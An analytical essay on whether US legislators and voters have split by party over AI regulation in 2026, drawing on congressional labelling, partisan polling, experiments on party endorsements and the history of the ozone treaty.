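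The companies were already adjusting to the new majority. Miller and Morris report that Palantir and Meta had hired lobbying firms with closer ties to Democrats before the vote, and that OpenAI had hired Jessica Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader's daughter. Conway, the donor who left Leading the Future, has started an effort to improve Silicon Valley's relations with the Democratic Party.

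## Whether legislators and voters have split by party over AI

By June 2026, most members of Congress who had taken a public position on AI had sided with their party. Voters were much less divided by party. This difference may not last because, according to Zaller, people who follow politics tend to adopt the disagreements of the leaders they trust.

### Congress

That month, NOTUS sorted 256 senators and representatives into three groups, based on their public statements and the bills they had sponsored. It usually labeled members "critical" if they had sponsored safeguards or spoken skeptically about AI, and "positive" if they had argued for deregulation to advance AI. The rest were "mixed". NOTUS then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and NOTUS adjusted the labels in response.

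Nearly 60% of the Democrats ended up critical and fewer than 15% positive, while nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical. The Republicans who replied mostly wanted the government not to interfere, and several mentioned China, but none of those interviewed wanted no regulation at all.

The first version of the database put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their press staff called, emailed and texted to say that the word was too simple. Dave Min of California had told a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if politicians did not prepare for AI. After seeing his label, he sent a statement that also praised innovation, and NOTUS moved him to "mixed". The dozen changes lowered the critical share of the database's 134 Democrats by about nine percentage points. Without them, the breakdown of Democrats would have been nearly the reverse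 of the Republican one. Only one Republican office asked for a different label, and it wanted a more positive one.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the AI industry's campaign money obviously affects members of Congress. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind China. Their hesitation may have faded since June, given how many leading Democrats called for a pause or a ban after the party won in November.

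NOTUS admits that its method is subjective. It also covers fewer than half of the 535 members of Congress, and those who have said little about AI may be less partisan. A bigger problem for judging support for safety measures is that the labels describe attitudes to AI in general. One of its examples of skepticism is a remark about privacy by Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon. Its example of a positive attitude is an article by Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, about faster permits for infrastructure. Neither position shows whether the senator thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. A legislator could want data centers built faster and also want someone to test the models that run in them.

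Members of both parties also continued to cooperate on narrower subjects. Penta's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), a consultancy's advice to companies, cites a House committee that passed an AI security bill by 29 votes to 0 in June. The same month, Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley jointly demanded that data centers disclose their energy use. Penta expects such alliances to break up easily when the subject moves from disclosure to enforcement, much as Jacobson and colleagues found in the states.

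A few years earlier, local politicians in the two parties had been moving closer together on AI regulation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. Officials of both parties expected similar harms from AI, but Democrats supported more of the policies to address them. The later survey took place when Congress was still holding bipartisan hearings, so it cannot show whether local Republicans have since followed Trump. The narrowing gap suggests that the parties did not have to drift apart as AI became better known.

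### Concern, rules and trust among voters

The party gap differs in size, and sometimes in direction, between concern about AI, support for rules and trust in whoever would enforce them, so each needs to be measured separately.

The best evidence of change comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeated some of its questions over several years. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives its results on concern, and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers confidence in government and companies. For autumn 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports a national poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*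 (The Pulse of NH) covers one by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos.

Several pollsters asked about AI rules in 2026. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May about priorities for regulation, and the Star-Telegram reports a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favors a cautious approach to AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from a University of Maryland project. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed likely voters in Georgia in October.

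| Attitude | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concern** | | | | |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| Same question | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| High risk that AI leads to human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | +16 |
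| **Support for rules** | | | | |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| Formal review of advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| New federal agency for AI | University of Maryland, July 2026 | 85% | 79% | +6 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI | Georgia only, October 2026 | 82% | 61% | +21 |
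| **Distrust** | | | | |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew, 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| Same question | Pew, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew, 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| Same question | Pew, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The two parties were equally concerned in June 2025 only because concern had fallen among Republicans since 2023 and risen among Democrats from 31% in 2021. The polls from autumn 2026 show Democrats much more concerned than Republicans, as one would expect if both trends had continued. But those polls asked different questions, so the difference between the gaps doesn't measure how far the parties have moved apart. Pew Research Center asked its own question again in June 2026 and found that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, but *Young adults in the U.S. are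 increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the answers down by age, not by party.

Polling on extinction presents a similar difficulty. In July 2023, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), the AI Policy Institute found that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Despite this agreement, the 16-point gap of October 2026 may not be new. People can think something "could eventually" happen without considering the risk high, so a stricter question might have divided the parties in 2023 too.

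The parties differ less in their support for rules, at least in the national polls. Nearly two-thirds of Republicans supported a formal review before release, about the same share as independents (63%). The larger gap in Georgia may reflect the state, the later date or the question, which asked people to choose between more government regulation and companies regulating themselves. Georgia Republicans still preferred government regulation, two weeks after Trump and the AI companies had agreed that the companies would police themselves.

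Opinion on data centers varies even more. Penta cites a Heatmap News poll in which 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national moratorium. But in Georgia, 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centers for AI. A candidate who expects voters of both parties to dislike data centers could therefore be wrong in some states.

### Trust in whoever enforces the rules

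Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans became more confident than Democrats that the government could regulate AI effectively, reversing the earlier pattern. This is probably because Trump replaced Biden, since people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, whatever the subject. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had more trust in the European Union (54%) than in the United States, while Republicans had less (33%).

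A Fox News (2026) poll supports the same conclusion. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, but 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had confidence in it. Trump had promised to regulate as little as possible, so these voters were probably expressing confidence in him.

This distrust could weaken support for a particular safety law even among voters who like the idea. A Democrat who wants the government to test AI models might still not want Trump's Commerce Department to do it. Under a Democratic president, Republicans might have the same objection. Advocates could reduce the problem by giving the job to an independent agency, but a new agency is harder to get through Congress.

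The growing gap over AI companies is harder to explain by the change of president alone. In 2024, both parties viewed the companies about the same. Since then, according to an Axios Harris survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), Republicans have come to like them more and Democrats much less. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told NOTUS that the industry's leaders had visibly attached themselves to Trump, for example by attending his inauguration, which made them easy enemies for Democrats. If that is why Democrats like the companies less, they could come to distrust Anthropic too, even though it has supported safety laws and quarreled with Trump.

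### Which party voters trust on AI

Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI in the autumn of 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Nearly one in five trusted both equally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Only about half of each party's supporters said their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

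Voters' preferences between the parties on AI look more settled when a poll offers fewer options. In April, Fox News (2026) reported that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Almost everyone chose a party, but five months later more than half of the public told AP-NORC they trusted neither party or both equally. Many of the people who named a party in April probably had only a slight preference.

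Democrats had also gained little from Trump's unpopularity on AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling it, nearly three times the share who thought Democrats would do better. This left an opening for either party. Democrats may have used it by November, since many more Democrats than Republicans said in the exit poll that AI and data centers had been important to their vote. But those answers don't show whether these voters thought their party handled the issue well.

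### Before and after the "hoax" posts

Trump called fears about AI a hoax in posts in mid-September 2026. No pollster appears to have published results by party for the same question asked shortly before and shortly after. The AP-NORC survey ran from September 24 to 28, about ten days after the posts, so it shows only opinion afterward.

Most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, which limits how much Trump could have changed their views on AI risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. If Trump did persuade many of his supporters that the danger was imaginary, a large number of them still wanted protection from it.

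The overall level of concern may not have changed much either. In January, six in ten voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly, and in September, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that its development was too fast. But the total could stay stable even if Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions, as they did between 2023 and 2025.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may be the best baseline. It reports results by party for questions the center asked in February and March and repeated in June and July. Asking those questions again would show whether Republicans had changed their minds since the summer. But it would not isolate Trump's influence, because the heads of three AI companies had called for a slowdown just before he posted, and OpenAI disclosed new incidents later that month.

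### How firm the agreement is

Some of the agreement between the parties comes from how pollsters choose their questions. The University of Maryland project picked policies for its series because earlier surveys had consistently found majorities for them in both parties. The small gaps it found between the parties are therefore real for those policies but are weak evidence about the next bill in Congress. The AI Policy Institute has an interest in finding support for caution, and its question about a formal review mentioned no delays or costs. Neutral pollsters also find broad support for regulation, so the institute is probably right that voters favor caution, but the 64% support it found among Republicans could fall once opponents start talking about China.

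Many people also agree with whatever statement they hear. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption. The survey showed voters statements about AI without naming the speakers. Some 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man", one of the two statements with the highest net agreement. But 38% agreed with Sam Altman that AI would bring enormous gains to the quality of life, and only 18% disagreed. More voters also agreed than disagreed with David Sacks that the country should cut red tape for AI companies. A campaign could probably push people with such loosely held views in either direction.

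Toscano and Stone also found that Republican voters in the states Trump won most easily said they would be less likely to vote for a Republican who supported preemption, while those in Democratic states said they would be more likely to. Toscano and Stone advise taking such statements about future votes "with a grain of salt".

In other countries, ideology seems to matter little. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who considered AI risky were more likely to want regulation, but where they placed themselves on the left-right scale made no clear difference. When respondents chose between two hypothetical sets of rules, they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a set that put safety first than one that put innovation first.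 The rules covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about extinction.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that ideology did not shape preferences between national and international regulation, but they pooled results from seven countries, which can hide a division in one of them. They also found that Americans as a whole had no clear preference. Fox News found a similar balance in May, when 51% of American voters favored coordinating AI rules with other countries and 49% favored acting alone. But about six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. This division is more serious for safety advocates than the 6-point gap on protecting the public, because the treaty that Sanders wants with China depends on coordination.

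The gap is widest when a question names a politician. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey in which 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would do better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was about ten points smaller than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy, perhaps because AI was a newer subject. But most respondents knew which candidate they preferred before they heard the question, and many may have simply named that candidate.

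## Experiments on how party endorsements change opinion

Polls can show that Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI, but not whether their leaders caused the disagreement. In experiments, researchers can get closer to an answer by describing the same policy to everyone and randomly varying who they say supports it.

### Party labels and policy content

In the experiments reported in *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003), party labels affected opinion far more than the content of the policies did. Cohen gave 79 strongly partisan students what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. The generous version of the plan gave a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, and the strict version gave $250 a month for no more than 18 months. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read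 the reverse.

On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the plan 5.46 if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without. Neither group clearly preferred one version of the plan to the other. But when Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they ranked the details of the plan near the top and the views of typical Democrats and Republicans last.

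Party labels swayed students even when they had noticed the details. In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, those who saw no labels preferred the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31. Those who saw labels preferred a strict plan from Democrats (5.00) to a generous one from Republicans (3.20), and knowing more about welfare did not prevent this. In a third experiment, labels also reversed the preferences of conservatives, although they said they had read just as carefully and remembered about as many details. A fourth suggested that the labels changed what students assumed about the policy and which moral values they thought it served. Similarly, a Republican might see mandatory AI testing as a defense against hackers when Republicans propose it and as red tape when Democrats do.

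These were small samples of students whom Cohen had picked for their firm views, and few real bills divide the parties as cleanly as his invented ones. Barber and Pope (2019) used real statements by Trump, who as a candidate had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. In an example from BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology*, some people read that Trump supported raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour and then gave their own view, while a control group answered without hearing about Trump. The people most likely to follow him, whether his position was liberal or conservative, were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty affects opinion more than ideology does.

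If that also holds for AI, Trump could probably persuade many of his supporters either to accept mandatory testing or to reject it. But the result for people with little political knowledge may not hold outside an experiment. Zaller's model predicts that attentive people follow cues most. Inattentive people usually aren't swayed because they never hear what Trump said, but Barber and Pope gave every participant the message and named him as the speaker.

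### When a party reverses itself

Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, tested party influence outside the laboratory by surveying the same people in Denmark five times around two sudden policy reversals by their party. The Danish Liberal Party had changed its position on how long people could claim unemployment benefits and on early retirement pensions, according to Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. Its voters changed their views with it, on issues that many of them already cared about.

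In *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, Slothuus and Petersen studied policy shifts by Denmark's main center-right parties in 2010 and 2011 and found changes in opinion about as large as those in experiments. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found that Finnish voters' preferences also shifted when their own parties cut back welfare.

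Studies of sudden party reversals help address Zaller's objection that politicians often anticipate what the public will want. When a party reverses itself overnight and its voters follow soon afterward, the party probably did not copy them. Voters may still have responded to the arguments and news coverage that came with the reversal, and these studies can't fully separate those influences from the effect of the party's name.

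Ordinary survey experiments may understate how much parties influence opinion. Slothuus, in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion*, points out that many participants know their party's position before a researcher tells them. Hearing it again changes little, so the experiment doesn't measure the influence the party had already had on their opinions.

### Proposals from one party, both parties or experts

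Safety advocates also need to know how people respond when the two parties propose a policy together. The best evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole et al., 2022) reports an August 2020 survey of 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Each person read one of two plans. One imposed severe restrictions for 18 months to keep infections low, and the other imposed fewer restrictions for six months to help the economy recover. The survey attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts that included the World Health Organization.

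People rated their support for the plan from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). Before reading it, they had rated how much they trusted, liked and felt warm toward each side's politicians and the experts, also from −3 to +3. The averages below leave out centrists.

| Who proposed the plan | Support for the plan | Feeling toward the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians from the respondent's own side | 1.00 | 0.65 |
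| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 | −1.76 |
| Both sides together | 0.93 | Not measured separately |
| Experts | 0.99 | 1.15 |

A joint proposal did nearly as well as one from a person's own side, and chance could explain the difference. It did clearly better than a proposal from the other side alone. Politicians could therefore gain support from the other side by making a joint proposal, without losing a noticeable amount from their own. Proposals from experts alone did equally well. People who felt warmer toward a proposer also supported the plan more, which suggests that dislike of the other side's politicians explains some of the gap, though the experiment did not vary those feelings.

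The effects were small, however. People's support for a plan was 0.34 points higher when their own side sponsored it than when the other side did, while Cohen's students had moved between 2.3 and 2.8 points on a scale of the same length. The content of the plan also mattered more than its sponsor. Average support was 1.26 for the stricter plan and 0.49 for the economic one, a difference more than twice the party gap. Even plans from the other side had more support than opposition on average.

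Several things could explain why Flores and colleagues found a much smaller effect than Cohen. They included people who only leaned toward a party, and they told participants who proposed the plan but not that anyone opposed it. Many participants had also been hearing politicians argue about lockdowns for months, so Slothuus's point about prior exposure applies. The effect was largest in Sweden and Italy, close to the average in the United States, and almost absent in Britain.

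American partisanship looked much stronger in a follow-up that autumn. Between October 30 and November 15, Flores and colleagues asked 2,463 of their American participants how the country should share Covid vaccines with other countries. Democrats rated a plan 1.13 if it came from Joe Biden and Democratic policymakers, and −0.15 if it came from Trump and Republican policymakers. Republicans rated their own side's plan 1.36 and the other side's −0.05. These gaps were about four times as large as the one in the first experiment and twice as large as the difference between the two plans themselves. The presidential election fell during the survey, which may be why the names had so much influence.

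Joint and expert proposals still did better overall, averaging 0.96 compared with 0.49 for plans from one party. But partisans rated their own party's plans higher than 0.96. The comparison is rough because the 0.96 average includes independents, but it suggests that during an election, partisans on each side might be somewhat less enthusiastic about a joint proposal than about their own party's plan.

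An earlier pair of experiments is even more favorable to joint sponsorship. *Party over pandemic* reports surveys of 1,802 Americans and 1,825 Britons in April 2020, when Covid was a new threat that everyone shared. People already preferred their own leaders' policies to identical ones from the other side. But policies from experts had more support than those from people's own leaders, as did policies from a bipartisan group in the American survey.

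### Applying the Covid results to AI coalitions

The case for seeking sponsors in both parties is fairly strong, but Flores and colleagues tested no plan without a sponsor, so their experiment cannot show whether joint sponsorship adds support or only avoids the penalty of having a single party as sponsor. This gap is important for formal review of advanced AI models, which most voters in both parties already seem to support. Advocates might do just as well by keeping politicians out of their advertisements, although they would still need politicians to pass the law.

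Flores and colleagues cite earlier climate research by Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman as evidence that people respond more to their own side's position than to the other side's. If so, a Republican voter would be influenced more by Republicans' position on an AI bill than by Democrats'. For advocates trying to persuade that voter, the lack of a Republican sponsor would be a bigger problem than the presence of a Democratic one.

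The AI alliances of 2026 also differ from the coalitions in these experiments, where politicians from both sides made a proposal and nobody spoke against it. When Hawley and Blumenthal propose testing, a Republican voter hears one senator from her party support the idea while her party's leader may be calling the danger a hoax. Bannon has never held elected office and Sanders is an independent, so the Covid results are weak evidence that their appearance together would reassure ordinary Republicans, though it may draw attention to AI. A bill that Trump and Democratic leaders proposed together would be much closer to what the researchers tested.

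The strong result for experts is similarly limited, because those experts were not tied to a party. Flores and colleagues warn that politicization damages experts' credibility, but they did not test what happens when a scientist endorses one party's bill or appears with its politicians. AI poses a further difficulty because many of its best-known experts run or work for companies that regulation would affect.

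### When people resist party cues

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which people who received clear information about a policy relied less on party cues. Encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect, which fits with Cohen's finding that careful readers followed their party too. The effect of information is harder to reconcile with Cohen's work, since his students had plenty of detail and still followed the party labels. The large effect of content in the first Covid experiment is closer to McKay's result. Perhaps detail helps most when the parties are less bitterly divided than in Cohen's invented report.

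This is a reason to tell voters what an AI bill would require companies to do. The advertisements against Trahan's draft contained almost nothing about its safety rules, so the names and accusations were the most useful information viewers had.

Personal interest also limits the effect of party endorsements. In *Party over Pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) studied a Danish dispute over public employees' pay and working rights. Party cues moved opinion at least as much as in earlier research, even among people with something at stake, but did not lead them to act against their own interests. A Republican whose electricity bill has gone up because of a data center may therefore ignore Trump's praise for the industry. Catastrophic risk rarely costs anyone money from month to month, so voters may be more willing to follow their party on AI testing than on data centers.

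*Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking* found that people who care a lot about an issue resist following their party in the ideologically "wrong" direction but follow it more quickly in the "right" one. If conservatives regard AI rules as more government interference, those who care most about AI could be hard to win over even with Republican sponsors. Presenting the rules as protection against foreign hackers might help, because conservatives already expect the government to provide security.

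### What is known about AI itself

Perhaps no published experiment has yet attached a party's or politician's name to an AI safety proposal. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which told some participants that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and told others that Republicans had. It tested how partisans react to misconduct by their own side rather than to an endorsement. It also asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. In a group of 1,477 people who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, 41% said yes. This suggests that a pause had considerable support on the right before Sanders or Bannon campaigned for one.

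Opinion on AI can also divide without an endorsement. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, found that average Republican support for developing AI rose above Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The paper suggests that partisans may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party controls the government. Vance's speech in Paris cannot have started the change, because it came two months later. But the data are correlational, and Trump had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order.

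There are two reasons to expect party cues to influence opinion more on AI than on welfare. Cohen thought labels would matter most when a policy's merits were ambiguous, as they are for most proposals for testing AI. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, on Canada's response to Covid, summarizes earlier research as showing that cues matter most on new and difficult issues, where people depend on the news for information. AI became more familiar during 2026, but most voters still have no direct way to judge whether a model could escape human control.

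As an issue becomes more prominent, more people hear what their leaders think of it, and they may take sides before they worry about it themselves. *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis* argues that something like this happened with Covid in the United States. Politicians divided over the virus well before most Americans felt threatened by it, and people may have interpreted later events to fit the opinions they had already formed. If so, a serious AI accident might not bring the parties together, because supporters of each could see it as proof of what their leaders had been saying.

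More encouragingly for advocates, Cohen's students rated a plan more highly when it came from the party they would least expect to propose it, such as a generous plan from Republicans. He had not predicted this, and the sample was small. But if people react to AI bills the same way, Republican support for strict testing could persuade more voters than Democratic support would.

A pollster could test this fairly cheaply by reusing Toscano and Stone's anonymous statements about AI and naming the speakers for a random half of participants. The survey could also present a testing law to different participants as a proposal from Trump, Democratic leaders, both together, independent researchers or nobody. Other participants could read that Hawley supported the law and Trump opposed it, which is closer to the choice Republican voters have faced since September 2026.

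## Ozone depletion, a threat both parties acted on

In the Covid experiments, people rated a short plan a few minutes after reading it. Older threats show what can happen to a warning over decades, though their outcomes under different politicians can't be tested. Ozone depletion is the most encouraging of these cases. A Republican president who disliked regulation backed a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it unanimously.

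### From a hypothesis to a ban on spray cans

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because they were cheap and not toxic. Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs drifted upward and released chlorine, which acts as a catalyst, so a single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

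DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the idea that they damaged the ozone layer was "purely speculative". Consumer demand for spray cans fell by more than half anyway. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed, according to *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 study of DuPont's strategy. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The next year the EPA banned CFCs in most spray cans. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the public responded because people could easily picture skin cancer and lost very little by giving up sprays (*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007).

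Once the spray cans were gone, public interest faded. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, a fraction of its earlier figure. President Ronald Reagan's administration had little interest in new rules. American delegates to international talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

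In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and researchers disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused it. An international assessment in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause large ozone losses, which gave treaty negotiators good evidence of a threat. Aircraft measurements settled what had caused the hole only in late 1987, just after governments had agreed on the treaty.

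### The quarrel in Reagan's cabinet

The State Department and the EPA wanted a treaty that would eventually cut CFCs by 95%. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition within the administration, with support from the budget office and the Commerce and Agriculture departments. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) published a February 1987 memo in which Paul Gigot, a young White House aide, asked whether the science justified any reduction. He also objected to the policy because of who supported it, warning that Reagan would end up in "the unusual position of being allied with Germany's Green Party".

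Hodel lost some credibility when the press reported that he had recommended hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty. According to TIME's *Don Hodel’s Ray-Ban Plan*, he replied that this was only one of several options. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* casts doubt on whether he ever made the proposal.

Two arguments helped the other side. Secretary of State George Shultz made the first in a June 1 letter to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the cabinet's Domestic Policy Council. In the letter, released by the U.S. Department of State (1987), Shultz proposed taking the dispute to the president if some members still objected, and raised the prospect of "unilateral domestic controls". Under the 1977 law, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict American companies if no treaty did, while foreign competitors carried on as before. The second came from Reagan's Council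 of Economic Advisers, which had initially been skeptical. In May it estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 990,000 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut also seemed worthwhile.

On the morning of June 18, Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. Within a week he had initialed every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave most of the credit to Shultz, but the two were colleagues on the winning side. Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987, and Shultz later suggested that this helped Reagan understand the danger. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, told TIME that Reagan was supportive, especially once it was clear that businesses backed the treaty and could sell alternatives. There is no way to tell which of these mattered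 most.

On September 16, 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut CFCs by half by 1998. Democrats then controlled both chambers of Congress. The Senate had already voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for strong action, and it approved the Montreal Protocol without a dissenting vote in March 1988.

The White House chose not to publicize Reagan's decision in June, so Republican voters had little chance to follow his lead when it mattered most. Public alarm about CFCs had also begun more than ten years earlier. The case is therefore weak evidence that a president's endorsement wins over his party's voters.

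### The argument from costs

Sunstein thinks the treaty succeeded because its benefits to the United States far exceeded its costs. The EPA estimated that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer through 2165. It put the benefits at $1,373 billion even if the United States acted alone. Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, and the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good, but no systematic study at the time found that the treaty would leave the country worse off.

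He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases. Prominent studies suggested that Kyoto would cost Americans far more than they would gain, and President George W. Bush could cite a 95–0 Senate vote as evidence of consensus against it. Both parties supported the cheap treaty and opposed the expensive one, which suggests that cost mattered more than party. European governments also fit the pattern. Britain, whose chemical industry exported CFCs, resisted controls on them and later favored controls on greenhouse gases.

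Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes Sunstein's claim that the main lesson of Montreal is to use cost-benefit analysis. The dates partly support this objection, since the State Department and the EPA were already asking for deep cuts before the Council of Economic Advisers finished its study. The study probably helped to defend the American position inside the administration, but it cannot have created that position. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion. Fewer than half a dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators had far fewer opponents to win over than they do on climate change.

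### Why DuPont changed its mind

In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. The company said it was following the science, and its own researchers had concluded that summer that growing production would damage the ozone layer. It also had commercial reasons. The spray can ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFCs had earned them little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. Customers would not pay that while CFCs remained legal, so the company needed governments to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" for such coalitions of environmentalists and companies that profit from regulation.

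But the substitutes were not ready for many uses. DuPont had identified several by the early 1980s. When it announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether, however, car manufacturers were still asking for time to develop alternatives, as the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reports. A DuPont author later wrote in *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout* that the economic costs were high. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also rejects the claim that the treaty cost little. Replacing equipment was expensive for some owners, but Sunstein reports that the total cost was lower than first forecast.

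Earlier regulation had helped make the remedy cheap. The 1978 ban reduced what American companies stood to lose from a treaty and gave them a reason to look for substitutes. DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when further regulation seemed less likely, and moved back toward them when it seemed likely again. A cost-benefit study done in 1975, when DuPont was warning that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs, might have looked much less favorable.

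### The Republican challenge of 1995

In February 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline for ending CFC production from 2000 to the end of 1995. According to the EPA, companies as well as environmental groups had petitioned for a faster schedule. But after Republicans won the House in 1994, some of their leaders attacked the policy. Tom DeLay of Texas, the majority whip, wanted to repeal the EPA's authority to carry out the Montreal Protocol, and John Doolittle of California introduced a bill to restore the 2000 deadline. *Junk science on ozone* (Quiggin, 2003) includes the assessment that either bill would have amounted to leaving the treaty.

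AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995) describes a hearing on the science that Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, held in September 1995. He and the two sponsors claimed that a faulty NASA press release had frightened the government into moving the deadline. Fred Singer, a witness, said there was "no scientific consensus on ozone depletion". But Kevin Fay, who spoke for an alliance of 250 companies, defended the science. He admitted that in 1980 the industry had expected research to disprove the theory. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, defended the decision to act on the best science available at the time.

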